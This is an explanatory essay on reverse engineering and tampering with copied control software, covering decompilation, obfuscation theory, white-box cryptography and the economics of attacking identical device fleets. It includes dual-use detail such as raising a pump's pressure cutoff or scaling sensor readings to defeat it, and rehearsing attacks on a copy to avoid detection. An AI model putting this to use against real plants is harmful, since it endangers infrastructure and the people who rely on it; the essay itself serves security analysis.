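# Hacking and reverse engineering of deployed control software, and why systems that can be copied can be subverted

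## What an attacker can do with a copy of control software

Control software consists of the programs, settings and learned models that control what a machine does, such as when a pump stops, how hard a robot grips or which way a drone turns. It runs in waterworks, factories, cars and household appliances, and a growing share of it consists of AI models that engineers trained instead of writing by hand. Makers sell it inside their products, post updates on the internet and sometimes publish the code or model. Armies lose copies when the enemy recovers a downed drone. In each case, an outsider gets a working copy and can study it for as long as they like.

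*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) defines a man-at-the-end attacker as one who has full control over the computer on which the software runs. Someone with a robot on the workbench, for example, can pause its software halfway through a calculation, read the memory, alter a value and let it continue. By contrast, a bank's website runs on the bank's machines, and an outsider sees only the pages that come back.

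### What the buyer holds

A modern robot runs many programs at once. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) takes apart a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and describes a network in which sensors continually send data to computers, which send commands to motors. Unitree's own control programs run alongside open-source software that carries messages between the parts, and the robot keeps connections open to outside servers. The software in a waterworks is divided in much the same way. The equipment there is usually controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors.

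| Layer | In a robot | In a plant | Does the buyer hold a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware: software stored in a device that runs its hardware | Runs the motor drives, battery and cameras | Runs the PLC itself | Yes, inside the device |
| Control program and settings | Balance, walking, joint limits | The project file, which holds the program and settings that engineers load into the PLC | Yes |
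| Learned model | Recognises objects, chooses movements | Where there is one, predicts demand or tunes settings | Yes if it runs on the machine, no if the maker keeps it on a server |
| App | Phone app for setup and steering | Engineering software on a laptop | Yes, often without buying the machine |
| Cloud service | Updates, reports on the robot's state, further training | Remote monitoring | No, only its replies |

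To copy a learned model, an attacker needs its file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, train it further, and read its internals, as with a firmware file. This is called white-box access. Someone who can only send inputs to the maker's server and see the outputs has black-box access.

A maker can't easily keep the software that moves a robot on its own servers, because the robot has to react too quickly. Walking and gripping often run on cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds, and a delay that an office network would tolerate can make a robot fall over. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) places the fast loop of sensing, planning and acting on board the robot and leaves jobs that can wait, such as learning and updates, to the cloud. The software that matters most for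 safety therefore tends to ship with the robot.

An attacker who copies an encrypted file still has to decrypt it to read it. Unitree protected the G1's configuration with two layers of its own encryption. But a robot has to decrypt whatever it runs, and it generally carries the means to do so.

### How reverse engineering works

Engineers write programs as readable source code, then compile it, or translate it, into a binary, the form that a processor runs. Makers normally ship the binary and keep the source code. Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions from the product itself, without its design documents.

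Software is hard to reverse engineer because compiling it permanently discards information. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a survey of 246 papers, lists several losses, including the names programmers chose, data types, the larger structure and the intent behind the design. Compilers also rearrange a program to make it faster, so the same source code can produce quite different binaries.

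An attacker first needs a copy of the binary, which may be in an update file, an app's installation package or the device's memory. Mayoral-Vilches extracted all the stored files of a G1 from the robot itself. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to reopen a program they had recently worked on and repeat what they had done. Fifteen of them began by listing the readable text in the file and the standard functions that the program calls. Error messages are useful because the code that displays them is probably near the check that failed. One participant, who had seen a pop-up about the limits of a free version, searched the program for the pop-up's wording to find the licence check.

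A decompiler turns the binary back into approximate, readable source code. Practitioners skim this code for patterns they know. 11 of the 16 participants used constants, the fixed numbers in a program, as clues. One participant studying a router's firmware noticed code that compared a value with a series of constants. He thought it was checking which product the firmware was running on.

Skimming the code produced guesses, and 13 of the 16 tested their guesses by running the program. Most used a debugger, which halts a program at a chosen point and shows what is in memory. Five changed the binary to make it follow a particular path. They then returned to the code with a better question and repeated the process, which took from several hours to weeks.

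Votipka and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen volunteers cannot show how common each habit is. The loop itself has wider support, as *AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* finds the same alternation between reading code and running it across the research literature. It also explains why neither method is enough alone. Reading the code covers paths that may never run, but the reader has to approximate what the program would do on them. Running the program shows what it actually does, but only for the inputs tested. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand, makes both methods harder.

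### A pump that stops at eight bar

Suppose a small controller has to stop a pump before the pressure endangers a pipe. (The example is invented, and simpler than any real product.) An engineer might write the rule like this:

```
const float MAX_PRESSURE_BAR = 8.0;  // pipe is rated for 10 bar

void check_pump(void) {
    float pressure = read_pressure_sensor();
    if (pressure > MAX_PRESSURE_BAR) {
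        stop_pump();
    }
}
```

The remark after the two slashes is there for colleagues. Compiling throws it away, and the maker would normally strip out the names as well. What remains is a handful of processor instructions and, stored near them, the number 8. A decompiler might give back this:

```
void FUN_1a40(void) {
    float v1;
    v1 = FUN_13c8();
    if (8.0 < v1) {
        FUN_1510();
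    }
}
```

These lines preserve the program's logic, but they label functions only by memory address. An analyst cannot tell from them that the value is a pressure, that it is measured in bar, or that the pipe can withstand 10 bar.

If the first function reads the input where the pressure sensor plugs in, and the last one switches an output off, the analyst might guess that 8 is a pressure limit. To test this, the analyst runs the program in an emulator (a software imitation of the controller), feeds it readings of 7.9 and then 8.1, and watches the output. If the output switches off only at 8.1, the guess about the behaviour holds for those inputs. To work out the unit, the analyst needs another clue, such as the sensor's data sheet.

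An attacker can now change the 8 to a 12. In the usual 32-bit format for such numbers, this changes only one bit of the file. The pump still starts, runs and stops on command, but it keeps running at 9 bar, where it used to cut out, and at 10 bar the pressure reaches the pipe's limit. The controller raises no alarm because its only pressure rule is the one the attacker changed.

The altered file alone may not burst the pipe. A mechanical relief valve would still open, and the altered program might not start. Some devices have secure boot, a hardware-based check that allows only software signed by the maker to start, and changing one digit invalidates the signature. However, that check may well not cover settings that customers must be able to adjust. Surve and colleagues cite a real case similar to the pump example, in which the security company Trend Micro subtly changed the control parameters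 of an ABB industrial robot arm and the arm moved incorrectly without the controller detecting it.

A learned controller would have no line of code that sets the pressure limit to 8. If training had given it a limit at all, the limit would probably be spread across many weights. The analyst would have to find it mainly by trying inputs, and would change it by training the model further.

### Analysing, modifying and exploiting

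Analysis means finding out what the software does, for example that it stops a pump at 8 bar. Modification means changing the software, for example so that it stops the pump at 12 bar, but this alone changes only the attacker's own copy. Exploitation means using a flaw in the software to make someone else's machine do what its owner does not want. In the worst case, the attacker gains root access, which is full control over the device's operating system.

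*Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) separates exploitation from the rest of an attack because the attacker starts from a different position. An attacker with a copy in the lab has every tool and privilege. Against a system that someone else runs, the same person may start with only an ordinary visitor's view of a web page. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2020) adds that such attackers often own neither the software they exploit nor the devices and networks it runs on.

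Lab work helps attackers exploit deployed systems, since looking for vulnerabilities is one of the main reasons to reverse engineer a product. But the person who changed 8 to 12 has so far produced only one dangerous pump controller on a workbench. To get the change into a waterworks, they need access through something like a network connection, a stolen password or an engineer's infected laptop. Attackers have gained such access to real PLCs, but having a copy of the software was not enough by itself.

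### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that "any machine can be hacked" usually runs together two claims:

1. Whoever holds a copy of control software can learn what it does and change that copy.
2. What someone learns from one copy works against the others.

De Sutter and colleagues write that, given enough time and resources, attackers who can study and change their own copy of a program will always succeed against the protections now in practical use. Defenders can only delay them and make the effort not worth the reward. (Cryptographers have worked on stronger ways of hiding a program, but these remain far too slow for general use.) The field works from this assumption, but the measurements behind it are too limited to establish "always". Of the 571 papers that De Sutter and colleagues reviewed, 20 reported experiments in which people performed tasks, and the field has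 no agreed method for measuring how strong a protection is. The time needed could also be more than any attacker will spend. How much delay is worth having depends on the secret. Basile and colleagues contrast the key to a live broadcast, which may need to last five minutes, with a master key that must never leak. A pump controller may stay in service for many years, so its protection needs are closer to those of the master key.

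Whether what an attacker learns from one copy applies to others depends on how alike they are. A fleet is all the units in use that run the same control software, and if they are identical, a flaw found in one is present in all of them. An attacker who extracts a shared secret, a key or password that is the same in every unit of a product, can use it on the other units too. Copies can be alike even across product lines, as the router firmware with its list of product numbers suggests. Makers can counter this by deliberately making copies differ. De Sutter and colleagues credit such diversity with hindering large-scale attacks, although only 33 of the 571 papers they surveyed dealt with it. A maker can also fix the flaw, but the fix protects only the devices that have received it. The time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given device is the patch gap.

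Learning everything about one copy of a product may not help an attacker break into the others. If every pump controller had its own password, an owner could still take one apart and learn everything about it, but its password would not open any other controller. Even when the information does work on another machine, the attacker still has to reach that machine.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Armies faced this problem long before there were computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key. If too many people carried these materials, any battle in which one of those people fought could give the system away. The key had to be easy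 to remember and easy to change.

Kerckhoffs also rejected some authorities' view that a cipher need only last three or four hours because orders in war go stale. A besieged commander's report to the relieving army matters for longer than that, and once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. The same objection applies to a maker who uses obfuscation to delay attackers and then sells a hundred thousand identical units.

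In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He conceded that this might look unrealistic, but argued that it was safe because it was pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) argues that every secret in a security system is a place where the system can break, so there should be few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

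The principle tells designers what to assume while they work, but does not require them to publish a design. For control software, it is a strong argument against shared secrets, because an enemy who captures one unit also gets any key stored in every unit. A maker who signs updates with a key that never leaves the company, and puts into the product only what it needs to check the signature, follows the principle. Good key management does not prevent ordinary programming mistakes, which an attacker with a copy can also look for.

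The evidence for the claim about a single copy consists of proofs about what a program can hide, timed experiments on people and AI systems reading compiled code, laboratory break-ins, and machines that someone altered or examined after sale or capture. One break-in shows that a product can be opened, but it is weak evidence of how hard the next product would be to open. The claim about the other copies needs evidence from more than one unit: keys and code that devices share, attacks that researchers repeated on a second device or model, and records of real attacks across many sites. Counts of machines exposed to the internet help show whether an attacker could reach them, and trials of defences provide evidence on both claims.

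## What mathematics says a program can hide

Unlike the rest of the evidence, proofs do not depend on the attacker's skill or patience. Cryptographers have asked whether a maker could rewrite a program so that a buyer can run it but learn nothing else from it. In 2001, seven of them proved that no method does this for every program. Their result leaves open whether some programs can be protected this way, though people sometimes cite it as proof that every program's secrets can be extracted. The difference matters for the passwords and keys inside control software.

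### The ideal of a sealed program

A maker who keeps a program on a server gives outsiders only black-box access. The most that obfuscation could achieve is to make a copy in the attacker's hands as uninformative as that server. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this ideal into a definition and called it a virtual black box. An obfuscator takes a program P and produces a new program O(P), under three conditions:

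- O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
- O(P) is not vastly bigger or slower than P. Its size and running time may grow only as a polynomial of the original's, such as the square or the cube.
- Anything that someone can efficiently compute from the code of O(P), someone else can efficiently compute by only querying P.

The formal version of the last condition concerns yes-or-no questions. For every efficient attacker A who reads the code and answers 1 or 0, there must be an efficient simulator S who never sees the code, may only submit inputs to P, and satisfies

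```
| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with queries to P = 1] |  ≤  negligible
```

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any higher power of n as the program's size n grows. So if A can reliably answer a question about P by reading the code, S must be able to answer it about as reliably without reading the code. A stricter definition could require S to reproduce everything A might output. Barak and colleagues required only a single bit because they were going to prove that even this requirement is too strong.

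The hope was reasonable, because decompiled code is hard to read even when nobody has tried to disguise it. The full version of the paper (2010) says that Diffie and Hellman, who proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, thought it might be possible to achieve it by making an encryption program too confusing to invert.

### The proof

Choose two random secrets, a and b, each 128 bits long, and write two programs:

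```
lock(x):    if x equals a, return b; otherwise return 0
tester(P):  run program P on input a;
            if it returns b, return 1; otherwise return 0
```

Lock resembles a password check. Tester is odder, because its input is itself a program. (It also needs a time limit, since P might never finish. The limit on slowdown ensures that an obfuscated lock still finishes in time.)

Someone who can only query these programs sees lock return 0 for every x they try and tester return 0 for every program they submit, unless they guess a or submit a program that happens to turn a into b, without knowing either value. There are 2^128 possible values of a, or about 3.4 × 10^38. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026), a set of lecture slides, shows for a close variant that q queries succeed with a probability of at most 2q/2^128. At a billion queries a second for thirty years, q is about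 10^18, and the chance of success is still below 1 in 10^20. In practice, the querier cannot tell lock from a blank program that returns 0 for every input.

Someone who holds the code of both programs can give lock to tester as its input. Tester runs lock on a, gets b and returns 1. With the blank program in lock's place, tester would return 0 (unless b happened to be all zeros, a chance of 1 in 2^128). Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the rewritten lock must still turn a into b and the rewritten tester must still check for it. The attacker can therefore tell lock from the blank without understanding either program or knowing a or b, while a querier can do no better than guess. No simulator can match this attacker, so no obfuscator meets the definition for this pair of programs.

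The querier can't use the same trick, because the tester needs a whole program as its input and a querier has only a list of answers. A program is a short description of its behaviour on every input, and its holder can pass that description to other programs. Barak and colleagues regard this difference between holding a program and querying it as the essence of all their impossibility proofs.

The argument so far uses two programs, but the definition covers a single program. An extra input bit can combine them into one program that runs the lock when the bit is and the tester when it is 1. The attacker makes two copies of the combined program, fixes the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the tester copy on the lock copy. Block gives a shorter version with a third secret, c. The program returns b on input a, returns c if its input is a program that turns a into b, and otherwise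 returns nothing. Because the program itself turns a into b, anyone who runs it on its own code gets c.

The proof still had a gap, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and an obfuscated circuit may be too long for the attacker to feed to itself. Barak and colleagues therefore replaced tester with a version that gives out the bits of a in encrypted form, performs single logical operations on encrypted bits, and checks whether a string of encrypted bits decrypts to b. An attacker with lock's code can work through it gate by gate, using tester for each operation, and arrive at an encrypted b. Someone who can only query lock can't do this, because they don't have its code. This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But an efficient obfuscator would itself imply that they exist, so efficient obfuscators are impossible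 even without that assumption.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not show that any particular program is exposed. Barak and colleagues call their own example "somewhat contrived". It accepts programs as input and checks them for a secret, which no pump controller does.

The impossibility result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, if it has to hide only one bit, or if the rewritten program may occasionally give wrong answers. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that encrypts or signs with it. So a secure cipher doesn't guarantee that a maker can safely hand out a program containing the key.

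Password checks are a more promising case. They are point functions: they return 1 on a single secret input and 0 on everything else. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) reviews several ways to hide that input. In the simplest, the program stores only a hash of the password, hashes whatever the user types, and compares the two. The security proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. Other constructions avoid that idealisation but need unusually strong assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are.

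A short password can be guessed even if the program hides it perfectly. The ideal still lets an attacker try inputs, so a four-digit code can be found in at most 10,000 tries. An attacker can also delete the password check and let the program continue as if the password had been right. This gains the attacker nothing if the correct password releases something the program needs, such as the key that decrypts the rest of it. Constructions that do this also exist.

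The ideal can also fail for the kinds of encryption and signature programs that devices actually use, not only for contrived ones. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) considers attackers who start with some extra information. It shows that, given suitable extra information, the ideal fails for all pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random) and for many standard forms of encryption and signature. In one of its proofs, the extra information is a locked message that opens only for someone who supplies a short program that gives the right answers to a long list of inputs. Anyone who holds the obfuscated program has such a program. Someone who can only query it has just the answers, which look random and so can't be compressed into a short program.

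That result depends on a weaker kind of obfuscation being possible, which was still a conjecture in 2014. The locked message is also specially made for the proof, so the theorem doesn't give anyone the key of a real device. Still, it means a maker can't expect the full ideal for these functions in every setting.

### A weaker goal that cryptographers have reached

The weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which Barak and colleagues defined as a possible way around their own theorem. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, then after iO is applied to one of them, no efficient algorithm can determine which one it was.

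Suppose one engineer writes "stop the pump if the pressure is above 8 bar" and another writes "keep running if the pressure is at most 8 bar, otherwise stop". If the two programs are padded to equal length, iO hides which version was obfuscated. It isn't guaranteed to hide the 8, since both versions stop the pump above that pressure. One simple but hopelessly slow way to achieve iO is to replace every program with the alphabetically first one of the same size that does the same job. Both engineers' programs then become the same text, which may be quite readable.

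Although its definition looks weak, iO can hide any secret in a program P that some other method could hide, even a method nobody has discovered yet. If M(P) is that method's output, applying iO to it can't reveal the secret, because anyone who holds M(P) could do the same. P padded to the size of M(P) does the same job as M(P), so their iO versions look alike, and the iO version of the padded P therefore hides the secret as well. Goldwasser and Rothblum named this property best-possible obfuscation and proved that for efficient obfuscators it is equivalent to iO. The guarantee is relative, so if every way of writing a program leaks its key, the iO version leaks it too.

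Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) of all circuits in 2013, but they couldn't base its security on problems that cryptographers already believed to be hard. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proposed a construction that could. Breaking it would require solving at least one of a few problems that researchers had studied for years, such as solving linear equations with added errors. So iO is possible in principle if those problems are all hard.

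The construction is too slow to use. Sahai told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that each transformation in it adds a huge overhead and that even estimating the total isn't practical. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that the mainstream protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

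Size was an early obstacle to obfuscation. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the obfuscated version of a formula with s gates first grew roughly as s^10.92, and later as s^5. Even s^5 is 10^15 for a thousand gates. Later constructions need only about twice the original size plus a term that depends on the security level, the input length and sometimes the circuit's depth. This is a great improvement in theory, but the extra term can still be large and the program slow.

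The most concrete attempt to reduce the running time comes from Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one very slow stage with simple matrix products, and they estimate that this stage now runs at least 2^118 times faster. The other stages are still extremely slow, and the improved stage takes up less than 10^-31 percent of the estimated running time that remains. The faster design's security is also less certain, because the proof relies on newer assumptions, one of which Suegami and colleagues introduced themselves.

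Measurements, as opposed to estimates, are rare. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the team's work, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the four bits are the input, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and a person could list the output for each one in about a minute.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the method performs. In slides from a June 2025 talk on Diamond iO, Suegami noted that the implementation encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, omitted the last step needed for full iO, and used settings that were perhaps too optimistic about security. In the *Machina iO* roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that includes the team, set a target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026, which it described as the first practical iO beyond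 the scale of a lookup table. In July 2026 Buterin still called Diamond iO infeasible, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from use in special cases. Those cases would not include controlling a robot that has to correct its balance every few milliseconds.

### Why keys keep coming out of ordinary software

Makers can't wait for iO to become practical, because a device that decrypts its own updates needs a key today. If the device has no protected chip, the key has to sit in the software. White-box cryptography is an attempt to build the key into a cipher program so that even someone who can read and run every instruction can't extract it. Designers usually merge the key into large tables and scramble the values that pass from one table to the next.

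White-box cryptography has a poor record. Buterin, in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), writes of "a graveyard of failed attempts at white-box cryptography". This is one informed observer's verdict, not a count of broken schemes, but the structure of ordinary ciphers helps explain why the attempts fail.

The designers of those ciphers assumed, as Kerckhoffs had, that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. They also assumed that the enemy sees only the cipher's input and output. Inside the cipher, each early step of the calculation uses only a small piece of the key. In the widely used cipher AES with a 128-bit key, an early step combines one byte of the message with one byte of the key, and a byte has 256 possible values. Someone who can watch the intermediate values can test the 16 key bytes separately, which takes 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses instead of 3.4 × 10^38.

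Scrambling the tables is meant to prevent this comparison. But each table has to undo the scrambling of the one before it for the cipher to work, and the scrambled values often remain statistically related to the real ones. The attacker can also run the program as often as they like on inputs they choose, or corrupt a value partway through and see how the output changes. A cipher that withstands every attack from outside may have little resistance to these attacks.

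No one has proved that a white-box version of AES is impossible. Barak and colleagues proved that certain ciphers cannot be protected, but they had built those ciphers specifically for the proof. White-box designs still have neither a proof of security nor a long history of surviving attack. Ordinary ciphers also lack clean proofs, as Buterin points out, but they have stabilised after some fifty years of designs, breaks and repairs.

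*Obfuscation (Part III)* describes local mixing, a new attempt to give obfuscation the same treatment. It turns a program into a circuit of simple logic gates, adds junk gates, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups with different gates that do the same job. Its designers hope to use AI to compress decades of attack and repair into a few years, which Buterin calls a wild and risky bet.

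Commercial obfuscation has even less mathematical support. In *Obfuscation* (2026), the first part of his series, Buterin compares it to the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and says that such obfuscation is regularly broken. It may still slow an analyst down, but that has to be tested by experiment. Hardware changes the problem because it can hide part of the calculation from the attacker. Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used secure hardware to achieve the virtual black box that software alone cannot provide.

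### What perfect obfuscation would not prevent

Even if a maker had an obfuscator that met the ideal for its product, the buyer could still run the program, and for many purposes running it is as good as reading it. If the program decrypts update files, an attacker doesn't need to extract the key, because the program will decrypt any file they give it. They can also copy the whole program and decrypt the same files on a second machine.

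Copying also defeats limits that rely on a program remembering past use. Buterin notes that obfuscation can't stop a program from being copied, so software alone can't reliably keep count of anything. If a program locks itself after ten wrong passwords, an attacker can make nine attempts, discard that copy and start again with a fresh one. A server can enforce such a limit because the maker holds the only copy.

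Barak and colleagues point out that if someone can work out a function exactly by querying it, there is nothing left for obfuscation to hide. The pump controller that stops at 8 bar is an example. An analyst who knows that the limit lies between 0 and 20 bar can find it without a decompiler by trying 10, seeing whether the pump stops, and continuing to halve the range. Eleven tests locate the limit to within a hundredth of a bar.

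An obfuscator has to preserve the program's behaviour on every input, including behaviour the maker never intended. If a controller accepts commands from anyone who leaves the user name blank, its perfectly obfuscated version does too. A memory error might not survive in the same form, because it depends on how the program is laid out. Attackers can search automatically for inputs that trigger flaws, using their own copy of the program, without alerting the maker. At a thousand attempts a second, a flaw that one random input in a million triggers should turn up in about 17 minutes. A flaw that needs a particular 128-bit value would stay hidden, for the same reason that the lock's secret does.

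Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop someone from altering the machine. An attacker can make the pump run up to 12 bar without finding the 8 bar limit in the code, by inserting a few lines that multiply every sensor reading by two thirds before it reaches the obfuscated program. The program then receives a reading of 8 when the pressure is 12 bar, so it keeps the pump running until the pressure passes 12.

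## Why a flaw in one copy can endanger every copy

An attacker who has fooled one pump controller on a workbench has not yet harmed anyone else. The work threatens other owners because the attacker could practise on it where nobody was watching, and because finding a flaw costs the same however many devices share it. Simple formulas give a sense of how large these two effects could be. (The numbers put into them here are invented, unless the text names a source.)

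### Practising where nobody is watching

Suppose the staff of a waterworks detect each attempt to break into their controller with probability d. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all go unnoticed is

```
(1 − d)^k
```

With d = 0.05, a single attempt has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that every attempt goes unnoticed falls to about 49% for fourteen attempts and about 0.6% for a hundred. An attacker who needs a hundred tries will therefore almost certainly alert someone if they make them all at the waterworks. If they make the first 99 on their own controller, where failures alert nobody, and only the last one at the waterworks, they have a 95% chance of going unnoticed.

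Practice rarely prepares an attacker that well, because the real controller may have different settings or an older version of the firmware. Let s be the chance that any one live attempt works. The chance of succeeding before anyone notices anything is then

```
s(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))
```

An unprepared attacker with s = 0.01 succeeds unnoticed about 16% of the time, because some attackers happen to succeed early. If practice raises s to 0.5, this rises to 90%.

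The assumption that each attempt is detected independently is doubtful. If the alarm system doesn't cover a certain kind of attack, it will miss every attempt, so practising on a copy does little to help the attacker stay hidden. But staff who notice one odd event may watch more closely afterwards, which makes failed attempts on the live system even riskier for the attacker than the formula implies.

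Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, considers whether a maker could deter trial and error with a program that has 12 ways in, 11 of which freeze it permanently. He concedes that this works only against an attacker with a single copy, who has a one in 12 chance of getting in. An attacker with 12 copies can try a different way on each and is certain to find the open one, after 6.5 tries on average.

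The security researcher Dave Aitel thought even this overstated the defender's advantage. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) pointed out that a researcher fully controls the program under study and can restore it after any damage, so one copy is enough. Swire replied that some software runs only on other people's systems, where a researcher may not have continuous access. That is true of a cloud service, but not of a controller that anyone can buy. A chip that physically destroys its key when someone tampers with it would restore some of the difficulty for the attacker, because each mistake would use up a device.

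### One search, many targets

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack costs an amount F, which the attacker pays once. Using it costs a further c per device, for such things as reaching the device and avoiding detection. If each device is worth v to the attacker, an attack on n devices pays when

```
nv > F + nc
```

Let F be $200,000, c $5 and v $50.

| Target | Value to the attacker | Cost | Result |
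|---|---|---|---|
| One device | $50 | $200,005 | Loss of $199,955 |
| 10,000 identical devices | $500,000 | $250,000 | Gain of $250,000 |
| 10,000 devices that each need a fresh search | $500,000 | $2,000,050,000 | Loss of about $2 billion |

With identical devices, the attack becomes profitable at F/(v − c), or 4,445 devices. If every device needs its own search, the attack is profitable only if v is greater than F + c, however large the fleet is. An owner can therefore be at risk because of how many other people bought the same product, even if their own device isn't worth attacking on its own.

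But some devices are worth attacking individually. If a hostile state would pay $1 million to stop one particular waterworks, then F = $200,000 is worth spending even if no other waterworks has the same controller.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, build a more detailed model with the same two kinds of cost. They reason that if a new attack is expensive to develop, criminals who attack on a mass scale will keep using an old one as long as it brings in enough. The model predicts that these criminals will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and adopt new ones slowly. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported these predictions. The paper also cites earlier findings that attackers on the web used about 100 of some 50,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities.

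This is good evidence that the fixed cost matters to mass attackers. We can infer little about sabotage from it, because the data come from ordinary computer users and the model leaves out specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets.

Patching also changes the calculation by reducing n, the number of vulnerable machines. In the model, n falls exponentially as owners install fixes, and Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take more than six months. If owners patched 90% of the remaining machines every six months, a fleet of 10,000 would drop below the break-even point of 4,445 in about two months. If they patched only half every five years, the same drop would take almost six years.

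Designers of copy protection call the same problem "break once, run everywhere". One skilled person defeats the protection on a film or game, and everyone else uses the result without any skill. Swire compares this to video games, where players post secrets and cheats online almost as soon as a game comes out. The person who first breaks a system may not want money. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalls that Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s. Anderson writes that students in Germany, who could no longer subscribe legally, put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

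The comparison between copy protection and machines is imperfect because people who want free television install the crack themselves, whereas the owner of a waterworks doesn't want an attacker's program and won't help spread it. The attacker has to pay c for every device, and can't attack one that would cost more to reach than they are willing to pay. Devices that share a secret are closer to the copy-protection case, since using a leaked password takes no skill.

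### When secrecy helps the defender

Armies hide their defences, often with good reason, but keeping a design secret may seem pointless when an attacker can practise on a copy. Swire tried to explain the difference with the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first intruder may well fall in. If that intruder survives and warns others, or if a companion sees the fall, later intruders will walk around the pit. The owner can restore the surprise by filling it in and digging another elsewhere.

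Swire's 2004 article on the subject turned this into five variables: how well a hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how well they communicate, and how much the defender alters the defence in between. A controller sold by the thousand does badly on nearly all of them:

| Variable | Hidden pit outside one house | Hidden trick in a mass-produced controller |
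|---|---|---|
| Effect on a first attack | Strong | Possibly strong, if the attacker has never had a copy |
| Number of attacks | Few, and each is dangerous | Almost unlimited on the attacker's own copy |
| Learning | Little, if the intruder never gets back | A great deal, since the attacker can watch every step |
| Communication | Depends on survivors and witnesses | Fast and nearly free online |
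| Alteration | The owner can dig a new pit overnight | The maker must get an update to every device |

Swire calls the quality that the pit has and the controller lacks "uniqueness". According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he concluded that firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods all lack it, because attackers can probe them repeatedly with little effort. He still saw a place for some secrecy. Passwords and keys must stay secret, and surveillance may need to as well, since an intruder who sets off a hidden camera usually learns nothing about where it is. The same should apply to alarms on a waterworks' own network, which aren't part of the product, so an attacker can't buy a copy of them to practise against.

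In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire answered readers who objected that physical and computer security are too different to compare. He argued that the relevant differences are the number of attacks, learning and communication, and that some physical situations share those features with computers. The pit table illustrates this, since a pit would soon stop protecting anyone if burglars could rehearse against it.

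A more serious problem is that the model's variables are hard to measure. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post by the security specialist Adam Shostack, notes that Swire ranks them only as high or low. Shostack thinks the amount attackers learn is especially hard to estimate, and Swire agreed that it often is. Shostack also thinks that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Aitel complained that Swire never defines when a defence counts as "effective", which makes Swire's claims hard to test. The model is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a product than as a way to predict how long its secrets will last.

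### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Secrecy makes flaws harder to find, both for attackers and for the testers who want to fix them. In 2002, Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under standard assumptions these two effects cancel exactly.

He started from a result about software reliability. Testers find the common bugs first, and the rarer a bug is, the longer it tends to survive. If programmers remove every bug that turns up, then after t hours of testing a large program fails at a rate of roughly

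```
failure rate ≈ K / t
```

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. A single bug's chance of escaping detection falls exponentially with testing, but a large program contains bugs of widely varying rarity, and together they produce this much slower decline. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

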